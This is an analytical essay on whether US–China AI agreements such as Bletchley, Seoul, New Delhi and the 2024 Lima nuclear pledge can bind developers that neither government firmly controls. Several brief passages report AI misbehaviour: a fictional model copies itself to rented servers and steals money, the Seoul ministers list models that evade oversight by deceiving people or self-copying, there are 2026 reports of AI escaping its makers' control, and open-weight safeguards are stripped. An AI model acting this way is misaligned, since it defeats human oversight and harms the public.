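# US–China agreement on AI principles when neither government firmly controls its AI developers

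## The scenario and what it assumes

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable AI models are American or Chinese, and proposals for international rules on AI usually start with an agreement between those two governments. Both governments joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. Their presidents affirmed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2026 the two governments opened a dialogue on AI and agreed on a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. But private companies build most of the models, so a government's promise about how models are built or released has little effect until those companies change what they do.

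In one possible future, the US and China agree on principles for advanced AI, but neither government can reliably make its developers follow them. The way some developers distribute their models extends the problem beyond those developers.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers use the model over the internet. The provider can refuse a customer, add a safeguard quickly or withdraw the model altogether, and a government that wants any of this knows which company to order. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Each copy then runs on its owner's machines, outside the developer's control, and the owner can train it further, including to remove the developer's safeguards. The African Futures and Innovation programme's *Why AI rivalry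 may actually make the world safer* (2026) describes the difference as a "kill switch" that somebody holds for a proprietary model but nobody holds for weights in general circulation. A company can also offer the same model both ways, and shutting down the hosted version then has no effect on the downloaded copies.

### Two uncertainties, four futures

Planners who cannot tell which future is coming often write several. In the usual method, described in Alberta CoLab's *Scenario Matrix*, they list the uncertainties, pick the two that are most important and most uncertain, imagine a plausible extreme at each end of both, and cross them to get four futures. They then write a story for each. A worked example from the UN Development Programme (UNDP) crosses social cohesion with the speed of technology adoption, so one of the four futures is a united but technologically stagnant society. FoAM,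 which publishes a guide to the method, notes that planners stop at two uncertainties because people find it hard to keep track of more dimensions. It also recommends treating each uncertainty as a continuum, since the real world will fall somewhere between the extremes.

The two uncertainties here are US–China relations and domestic control, meaning a government's ability to make AI developers in its territory act or refrain from acting.

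| | Firm control of developers | Weak control of developers |
|---|---|---|
| **The US and China cooperate** | The two governments agree on limits, and their companies keep to them. | The two governments agree on limits, and companies and users of open-weight models keep to them only when it suits them. |
| **The US and China are rivals** | Each government directs its companies in a race against the other. | Companies race one another, and neither government can steer or stop them. |

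The scenario is the top right cell. Cooperation here means only that the two governments have publicly agreed on common principles for advanced AI. They may still compete over chips, trade and much else. Weak control means that neither government can count on developers in its territory, or on the many parties that run and modify open-weight models, to follow those principles when doing so is against their interests. Control is visible only in those cases, because companies often do what a government would like for their own reasons, such as reputation or fear of lawsuits. An agreement can therefore look successful for years even if neither government has much control.

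It is easy to trust a grid like this too much. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, a paper on how planners use such grids, criticizes the method's apparent simplicity. One problem is that the axes may influence each other. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) concede this about their own grid in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND, an American research organization. The same is true here. A government that fears falling behind its rival has a reason to leave its companies alone, so rivalry tends to loosen control. Weak control probably damages cooperation in turn, since each side will see the other's companies breaking the rules and may suspect that the other government approves.

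The control axis also groups together two quite different governments. According to Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Washington does not own the leading American labs or decide what they build, and it cannot direct investment as Beijing can. If so, one government might be able to keep an agreement that the other could not. But a government that can direct investment cannot necessarily decide which models a company releases.

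### Published scenarios that come close

AI scenarios seldom include government control of developers as a separate uncertainty. A grid from the OECD (2024) crossed safety with inclusion. Pavel and colleagues crossed the centralization of AI development with which countries gain power from it. Anthropic, an American developer with a commercial stake in the matter, wrote two scenarios for 2028 that differ on whether America stays ahead of China. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses six uncertainties, including international cooperation but not government control of developers.

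The nearest match is the story "Decentralised mayhem", one of ten endings in *The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In late 2027 an American company releases the weights of a powerful AI agent, with safeguards that are supposed to survive hostile retraining. Civil society groups call for regulation, but governments are unconvinced, partly because open-weight models have become useful in public services. Within months a research collective breaks the safeguards without harming the model's performance, unrestricted versions circulate online, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The United States, the European Union and China then hurriedly pass matching laws against publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By then nobody can recall the dangerous weights.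 Enforcement is inconsistent, and the big powers often ignore attacks on their rivals.

This fictional account gives a believable order of events, in which identical laws in Washington and Beijing come too late to govern the model that prompted them. It is not evidence of what is likely. It is also an incomplete example of the top right cell, because the cooperation is limited. Relations between the major powers are worsening as they legislate, and the summit meant to bring them together draws mostly Western countries.

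"Augmented Growth", from the Government Office for Science, has the opposite gap. It scores 5 out of 5 on cooperation. Allied countries share safety standards for the most capable systems, but compliance with wider international baselines is only partial, and suspicion is growing that some nations are subverting them. In this scenario, the US government steers its leading AI companies through "a range of policy levers". The concern is therefore that some governments may be cheating, whereas governments in the top right cell may be sincere and still fail. An outside observer could have trouble distinguishing cheating from sincere failure.

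The most detailed picture of the top left cell, cooperation with firm control, is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), also known as Plan A. The project offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China agree to slow down together, so that the most dangerous stretch of development takes "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, as co-author Larsen told Axios. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the text, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them into data centers that the other side's auditors may inspect. Only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments "simply tell" those firms to sell to licensed customers.

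That addresses the problem of weak control, because the governments would need a hold over only a handful of suppliers instead of many developers. It works only while dangerous models need large numbers of chips. The plan's critics mostly raise a different objection, which is that the two governments are unlikely to agree to it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject, while a deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Even if Friedman is wrong and the two governments sign, they still have to carry out the agreement at home.

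### From a promise to a company's conduct

Carrying it out takes several steps. The governments agree on something. Each then turns the agreement into a domestic rule, because a promise between states does not by itself bind a private company. Each has to find out whether companies are following the rule, and each has to be able to stop those that are not. A break anywhere in this chain can leave a company free to carry on as before, however warm the summit. Four questions follow, and they apply to any agreement on AI:

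1. Whose conduct must change?
2. Does the government have the legal power to change it?
3. Does it have the information to know whether the conduct has changed?
4. Does it have the means to enforce the rule?

The importance of domestic control depends on whose conduct an agreement covers. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons covers a government's own armed forces, which already take its orders. A promise that developers will test their models before release covers private companies, and a promise that nobody will use AI to build a biological weapon covers everyone with a copy of a capable model, including people in third countries. Domestic control matters little for the armed forces and a great deal for the other two groups, so an agreement's success with the military is weak evidence that a similar text would work on companies.

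Plan A relies heavily on governments' legal power over AI developers, which can come from a statute, a license condition, a procurement contract or an emergency order. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, there is no single global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and everyone can verify what the others are doing. The plan therefore assumes that both governments can bind their developers. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan had left out an obvious possibility, that Washington might take over the companies. The reader cited past nationalizations and the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry.

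Researchers have done the most technical work on information. A United Nations brief (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising points for checking on frontier developers, since they cannot do without it. Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare to each other, and that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Other activities are much harder to observe. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects both technical and political barriers to checking some of them, and gives the example of detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons.

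A government's ability to observe the other side also affects what it is willing to promise. In "Diplomacy", another of the Centre for Future Generations' stories, the American and Chinese leaders agree to restrict public releases but decline to ban companies from developing more powerful models internally. They choose this partly because each can check whether the other is complying, since everyone can see a public release but not a private training run. Both governments privately admit that the deal leaves out the military work they worry about most.

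Enforcement depends heavily on how a developer distributes its model. A regulator can order the provider of a hosted model to cut off a customer or shut the model down, and can check the result by trying to use the model. If the model is open-weight, the regulator can punish the company that published it. That may well deter the next release, but every existing copy will still work, and the people running those copies may be unknown to the government or live abroad.

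### When a government cannot, and when it will not

A government may have weak control over its AI developers because it lacks the capacity to make them comply, or because it has the capacity but lacks the willingness to use it. The two cases look the same to outside observers.

The recall of an open-weight model is a plain case of missing capacity, for the reasons just given. A good example of missing willingness is the American treatment of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the African Futures and Innovation programme, the US government blocked the model's export for a time, then relented because it feared giving up its narrow lead over China. The government had shown that it could block the model, but its view of the drawbacks changed.

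Forecasting an agreement's effect requires knowing whether a government is unwilling or unable to control its developers, because the two change at different speeds. Unwillingness can end with an election or one bad incident. In the story "Diplomacy", an AI model copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, and within weeks AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas and the US president is calling on American companies to pause new deployments. Capacity takes longer to build. A year later in the story, the tools for verifying a pause are still not ready and plans for an international monitoring agency have moved slowly. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar real-world estimate, putting the monitoring technology that Plan A needs one to two years away, not counting the time to pass laws, hire inspectors and move chips.

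Unwillingness to control AI can also turn into incapacity. In "Decentralised mayhem", governments could have restricted the release of a powerful open-weight model but saw no reason to. A few months later they want to, but it is too late, as it would be for any open-weight model already published. Governments can also lose capacity more gradually. Astral Codex Ten points out that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that once a dangerous model can be trained on an ordinary university's hardware, almost anyone could hide the machines. Control through the chip supply would then fail even if both governments wanted it to work. A forecaster who expects a future incident to change minds in Washington and Beijing should therefore also ask which models will already be in circulation by then, and how many chips it will take to train another.

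## The Bletchley Declaration, signed by China in 2023

The United States and China first agreed on principles for frontier AI in November 2023, at the British government's AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a joint declaration. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. According to Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, Washington and Beijing had not signed the same international agreement since a 2018 deal on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Analysts welcomed the agreement after such a long gap, and Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre called it "very significant".

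### What the governments wrote

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing models, plus some narrower systems that could do comparable damage. The governments wrote that the strongest of these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". People might deliberately misuse a model, or a model might act against its makers' intentions. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mentioned disinformation. They did not say how likely a catastrophe was or what would count as one, but the United States and China had both now acknowledged in writing that private companies were building AI that might cause one.

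The Bletchley Declaration says that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. The governments also "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. They did not specify who should receive this information, or what a developer should do if a test went badly. Companies made no commitments in the declaration, so a company could have released an untested model without violating it.

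The strongest verb the governments apply to themselves is "resolve", which appears four times. They resolve to work together through existing forums, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support a network of scientific research, and keep up a global dialogue. These are all promises of discussion or research, except that the second includes a resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They come closest to regulation in a plan to build "respective risk-based policies", but the text immediately adds that approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. Most of the other verbs are weaker, such as "affirm", "recognise", "welcome", "note" and "encourage". The word "commit" does not appear in the 2023 text. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the declaration as a statement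 of intent, which seems right.

### The declaration and the four questions

Governments themselves could deliver the research and meetings the declaration called for, by paying scientists and sending delegates. The safety testing and the openness about dangerous capabilities had to come from companies, and the declaration gave governments no new legal power to require either, so each had only the powers its own laws already gave it.

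The declaration does more to help governments get information about AI models. Its agenda includes evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government, which implies that officials could not yet judge the models themselves. But it does not require companies to show their models to their governments, or governments to share their findings with each other. It also has no provision for enforcement, such as an inspectorate, a complaints procedure or penalties.

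The declaration also doesn't mention open-weight models. The phrase "all relevant actors" is broad enough to include someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards, but the declaration's encouragement is unlikely to influence that person.

The Bletchley Declaration is so loosely worded that it is almost impossible to violate, so the absence of reported violations does not show that it worked. A better test is how much of what came afterwards would not have happened without it.

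### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments produced four more joint texts at Bletchley and the summits that followed. The last is the only one that both the United States and China joined.

| Text | United States | China | What it contains on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Encouragement to test models and be open about dangerous capabilities |
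| Safety-testing statement, November 2023 | Yes | No | Agreement that new models need assessment before and after deployment |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Yes | No | Recognition of developers' "particular responsibility", with a reference to their own commitments |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | Very little on frontier safety |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Recognition of "industry-led voluntary measures" |

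The safety-testing statement came on the second day at Bletchley, when ten countries and the European Union met leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Rappler reported that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the governments "like-minded". China was not among them, and no Chinese company took part. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participating governments accept an increasing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models. They also "plan" to invest in testing and, if they can do so safely, to share results with countries where a model will be deployed.

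This was still voluntary, but it was much closer to a rule for companies than anything China had signed the day before. It would probably have happened without the declaration, since the governments were already close partners and most of the companies were American, so Britain could have gathered the same group without China. The participants, however, describe it as building on the declaration. Four large developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the British testers that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

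The texts from the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. The Australian government published them in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union joined a longer ministerial statement. The ministers described two severe risks: a model that helps someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe, with proposals due before the following summit.

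China attended the Seoul meeting six months after Bletchley but signed none of the documents issued there, which set out the Bletchley principles in more detail. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) calls the reason unclear and suggests that Beijing may have been reluctant to join arrangements it considered too Western. The Seoul meeting followed from Bletchley, where the governments had said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

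Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese firm among the 16 that originally agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, which the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure its models' risks and which risks it would treat as intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below its own threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". That is a much firmer promise than any government made at Bletchley, though each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

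Most of these companies would probably have promised something similar anyway. The White House had already obtained voluntary commitments from leading American developers, and OpenAI had adopted its own framework in 2023. Brookings found the Seoul commitments less specific than the White House ones in several respects, such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Zhipu's participation is more likely to have depended on Bletchley, because Beijing was already part of the process. Brookings interpreted Beijing's approval of the company's signature as a way to learn what happens when a leading Chinese firm signs something its government has not.

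The commitments also don't bind people who download a model after its release. Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, had both promised to withhold a model that was too dangerous. In the same announcement, Meta promoted its "open source" model Llama 3, and the institute said it was committed to open-sourcing its language models.

The pattern reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the statement and the United States refused. The statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) is mainly about serving the public interest and narrowing digital divides. In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment. Britain also refused, but because it thought the text was too vague on global governance and too weak on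 national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Vice President JD Vance told delegates too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

The United States refused mainly because a new administration, which had taken office three weeks earlier, had a different view of regulation. The refusal had little to do with Bletchley. France might well have held an AI summit even without Bletchley because it wanted to attract investment, and it announced commitments worth more than €109 billion.

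In February 2026 both powers again endorsed a common text, in New Delhi. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists some 90 countries as endorsers. The signatories recognise the importance of security in AI systems, but they describe nearly every initiative in the document as voluntary, non-binding or both. They also welcome open-source applications, where appropriate, as a way to spread the benefits of AI. The Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. According to TIME, China was "all but absent" from the summit. It endorsed the declaration anyway, so endorsing it evidently required little of China.

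The texts both governments signed were worded generally, and China did not sign the ones that went into detail about testing. Five texts are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is discouraging for the scenario. By the summer of 2026, each government was also gathering its own supporters. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, while 34 joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

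### The safety institutes and the scientific report

These summits also produced AI safety institutes. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to test new models and do research, and the United States announced its own at about the same time. By late 2024, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France had also set up institutes, and Brookings considered such institutes the "most concrete outcome" of the process. It added that they were not regulators. An institute cannot forbid the release of a model it finds dangerous.

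The first two institutes did not depend on the declaration. Sunak had announced the British one in a speech on 26 October 2023, six days before the governments endorsed the text. Vice President Kamala Harris presented the American institute's work as a way to carry out a commitment in President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). The summits may have had more influence on the later institutes, because the Seoul signatories explicitly supported creating and expanding such institutes.

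Ten of these bodies formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's founding statement, the Canadian government's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), traces it to an agreement made at Seoul. China was not a member, but it announced its own counterpart around the time of the Paris summit. CSIS notes that this body works somewhat differently from the British and American institutes.

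Britain's institute and the international network have both since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). At a later meeting in Seoul, its members continued to set out good practice for testing models (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*).

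The International AI Safety Report is the product most clearly linked to Bletchley, and the one in which China has remained involved. The countries at the summit agreed to support an independent review of the evidence on frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, became its chair. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition, had more than 100 expert contributors, and 29 countries nominated advisers. China Daily counts China among the countries that nominated or supported contributors. The United States commented on drafts of that edition but declined to back the final version.

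A similar report would probably have appeared eventually without the summit. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio, which presented its first report in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. But an interim version of the Bletchley report was ready by May 2024. The summit therefore gave governments a shared account of the evidence about two years sooner, which is a long time in AI.

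The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cannot make a company do anything. Its panel gives only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. The report does provide a little of the monitoring that the Seoul signatories failed to arrange. According to the 2026 edition, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and these frameworks differ in the risks they cover.

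### Do declarations build domestic rules or replace them?

Some people think declarations like Bletchley's help lead to legislation. A summit gives officials a reason to set up an institute, and its staff learn how to test models. Governments and companies begin to use the same terms. Once companies have publicly promised to publish safety frameworks, a legislator can propose making publication compulsory, and the companies will find it harder to call the requirement unreasonable. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said at Seoul that the company commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to speed up work on shared standards and help the public judge individual companies.

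Others think declarations take the place of law, because a minister can announce an agreement in an afternoon, while a statute takes years and antagonizes the industry. The government can then answer critics by pointing to what it has already done. For example, when Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, given that most developers had not provided the promised access, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

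Both views partly fit Britain. The institute survived a change of government in 2024, and its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. Britain therefore gained lasting expertise, but it still relied on voluntary access when the ministry gave that answer.

The replacement theory fits the European Union and California less well. The European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and passed its AI Act the following year, with binding duties for general-purpose models. California's legislature passed a bill on frontier models in August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, although the governor vetoed it. Legislators in both places evidently did not think the summits had solved the problem. The AI Act is also weak evidence for the opposing view, because the European Union was already working on it before Bletchley.

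The American institute is the best test, since it has served two administrations with opposite views. Under Biden, it reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and rewrote its mandate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the changes. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, the first two of which had been the main worries at Bletchley. It would also assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a turn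 away from reducing long-term risk and towards speed and competition.

That is a fair reading of the new mandate, but the testing continued. The center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, so the expertise remained even though the politics that led to it had changed.

The US center for AI safety has had a bad year since. A June 2026 executive order gave other agencies the lead on the government's voluntary access to new models. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report on ABC News, the center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year. It has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House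 office. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more attention and money.

None of this shows that the Bletchley Declaration reduced the pressure for American law. The administration that weakened the institute also refused to sign in Paris and argued openly against regulation, so it did not need a declaration as an excuse for not regulating. The replacement theory better fits a domestic agreement made in September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control alarmed the public. President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not explained how it would check their compliance.

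The record better supports a modest version of the first view. The Bletchley process helped governments learn about AI models but gave them no legal power over developers, and a new US administration could redirect much of what the process had built just by announcing the change. Even a weakened institute has some effect on domestic politics, though. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its safety findings. By then OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the center tests, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

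## Human control of nuclear and military decisions, 2024 and 2026

A government can more easily keep a promise about its own armed forces than one about private companies. The United States and China made such a promise on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, at the last meeting between President Biden and President Xi Jinping. Each government then published its own summary of the meeting. The White House wrote that both presidents saw a need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and that they also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

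The sentence on nuclear weapons appears in a paragraph about AI risks, though it does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, confirmed at a White House briefing in Lima that the sentence was about the intersection of AI and nuclear doctrine, and said the two countries had never made such a statement before.

### How the two governments reached it

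Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. Shortly before the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

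China was initially reluctant to agree. At the Lima briefing, a reporter noted that Beijing had recently refused to sign a text from a September 2024 meeting on military AI in Seoul, which the reporter described as ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches. (That meeting was separate from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.) Asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan did not elaborate beyond saying, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

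The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared the two governments' readouts. China's included an equivalent line on nuclear weapons, but only in the final sentence of the main body, which the institute thought might reflect Beijing's earlier reluctance. Much of the rest was a list of complaints. Xi warned that an America that "always says one thing but does another" would undermine trust, and he set out four "red lines", including Taiwan and China's political system. Beijing evidently cared more about those subjects. Still, China put the nuclear line in writing, so neither government can easily deny having agreed to it.

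### What the Lima statement covers

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a longer process. Satellites and radars scan for missile launches, and officers judge whether an alarm is real. Advisers then present the leader with options, and crews carry out any strike the leader orders. AI could be used at every stage, but the Lima statement mentions only the decision. The American policy of 2022 is broader, because it covers actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision.

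| Stage | What AI might do | Lima statement, 2024 | US policy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Detect a launch in satellite and radar data | Not mentioned | Human in the loop for critical actions |
| Advice | Assess the attack and rank possible responses | Not mentioned | Human in the loop for critical actions |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Human in the loop |
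| Execution | Transmit the order and launch | Unclear | Human in the loop for critical actions |

The difference matters most for early warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. His judgment came well before any decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could give his job to a machine without breaking the promise made in Lima. Its leader would still decide whether to retaliate, but based on an alarm that no human had checked.

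Targeting advice raises a similar problem. Suppose a model classifies incoming data as evidence of an attack under way and recommends one of three responses. The leader can reject all three, but the model has determined which options the leader sees and how urgent the situation appears. The leader may have no other source to check the model's assessment against.

Short warning times make this worse. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes less. Once the military has detected the launch and assembled the leader's advisers, only minutes may remain. People under such pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation, especially if the machine has usually been right before. A leader who approves a recommendation after four minutes has formally made the decision, but may not have controlled it. A stricter definition of control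 would require enough time to question the recommendation, some information that did not come from the same model, and a real possibility of saying no. The two governments did not say which definition they meant.

A leader could also decide in advance to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders, and by most accounts it left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. A government that replaced those officers with software could argue that a human had still made the decision by switching the system on years earlier. Most people would consider that a violation of the Lima statement, but the statement's wording doesn't make clear whether it is.

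Leaving early warning out is defensible. A good model might catch false alarms that a tired officer would miss, or confirm a real attack sooner, giving the leader more time to think. A complete ban on AI in these systems could therefore make an accidental war more likely. It would also have been far harder to negotiate, because both militaries would have had to discuss systems they keep secret. But the narrow wording omits the stages where AI seems most likely to be useful and where a mistake would be hardest for the leader to notice.

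### Why the pledge needs little control over AI companies

In Lima, each president made a promise about his own chain of command. This makes the four questions about domestic control much easier to answer than they are for the Bletchley Declaration, which asked for safety testing that only developers could do.

Human control of nuclear weapons depends on the conduct of the leader, the leader's advisers and the officers who operate nuclear forces. Both governments already have the legal power to direct these people. The American president is commander in chief, and Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Neither needs a new law to require a missile crew to wait for a human order. Each government can also enforce such a rule by dismissing or prosecuting officers who disobey, and by refusing to install systems it does not want.

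Private developers have little influence over these decisions. If an American company published the weights of a very dangerous model and many people removed its safeguards, that would not change who may order a nuclear strike. The two governments could therefore keep the Lima promise in full even if they had no control over their AI industries.

Outsiders could still interfere, for example by using an AI model to break into a warning system or to forge a message that appears to come from the other side's leader. A human would still control the decision but would be acting on false information. To prevent that, governments would have to influence what developers release and what others do with it. This is a separate task from keeping humans in control, and neither president promised to do it in Lima.

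The weak point is that Washington and Beijing each know how they make their own nuclear decisions but have to trust what the other says about its process. Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and stay in known places, but software is much harder to inspect. A government could show its rival a procedure with a human at every step, then change the program after the inspectors left. It would also be reluctant to let a rival study a system its survival might depend on.

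### Did it change anything?

The Lima statement is non-binding, so it creates no legal duty and no penalty for breach. Neither government can verify that the other is keeping it. It may also have changed nothing, because both governments may already have intended to do what they promised. Sullivan came close to conceding this when a reporter asked how imminent the danger was, and he said he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. American policy already went further than the statement, and it is hard to imagine Xi, who has concentrated authority over the Chinese military in his own hands, letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

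Sullivan defended the statement mainly as a beginning. "You need to start somewhere," he said, with basic principles, and the obvious one was that humans should decide. He was more worried about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He hoped the statement would support later work on reducing nuclear risk, including all the practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. But he did not predict that further steps would follow, and the incoming Trump administration had not assured him that it would carry out the agreement.

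A shared norm can be useful even if nobody can check compliance. An officer in either country who proposed an automated launch system would now have to explain why the president's public promise did not apply. Diplomats can also ask Russia or Pakistan to accept wording that China and the United States have both accepted, which is easier than asking them to accept an American text. China also changed its position, at least in public. It had earlier resisted a similar text in Seoul, which it would have had little reason to do if the statement were entirely empty.

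These benefits are real but small, and events over the next two years only modestly support the idea of a foundation. On 19 November 2026 Xi hosted President Trump and Russia's President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua, the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration would have been a natural place to repeat the sentence from Lima and add Russia to it. Its four numbered points include one on refined petroleum and another on the International Criminal Court, but none on AI.

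The promised dialogue has no date. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February 2026. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, told AP that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks. Sullivan had hoped for roughly the same thing in 2024.

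### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi also met separately that day for an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described it as their third meeting of the year. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two men had reached an agreement on military AI, which he listed among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Reuters reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The agreement he described would extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to war in general.

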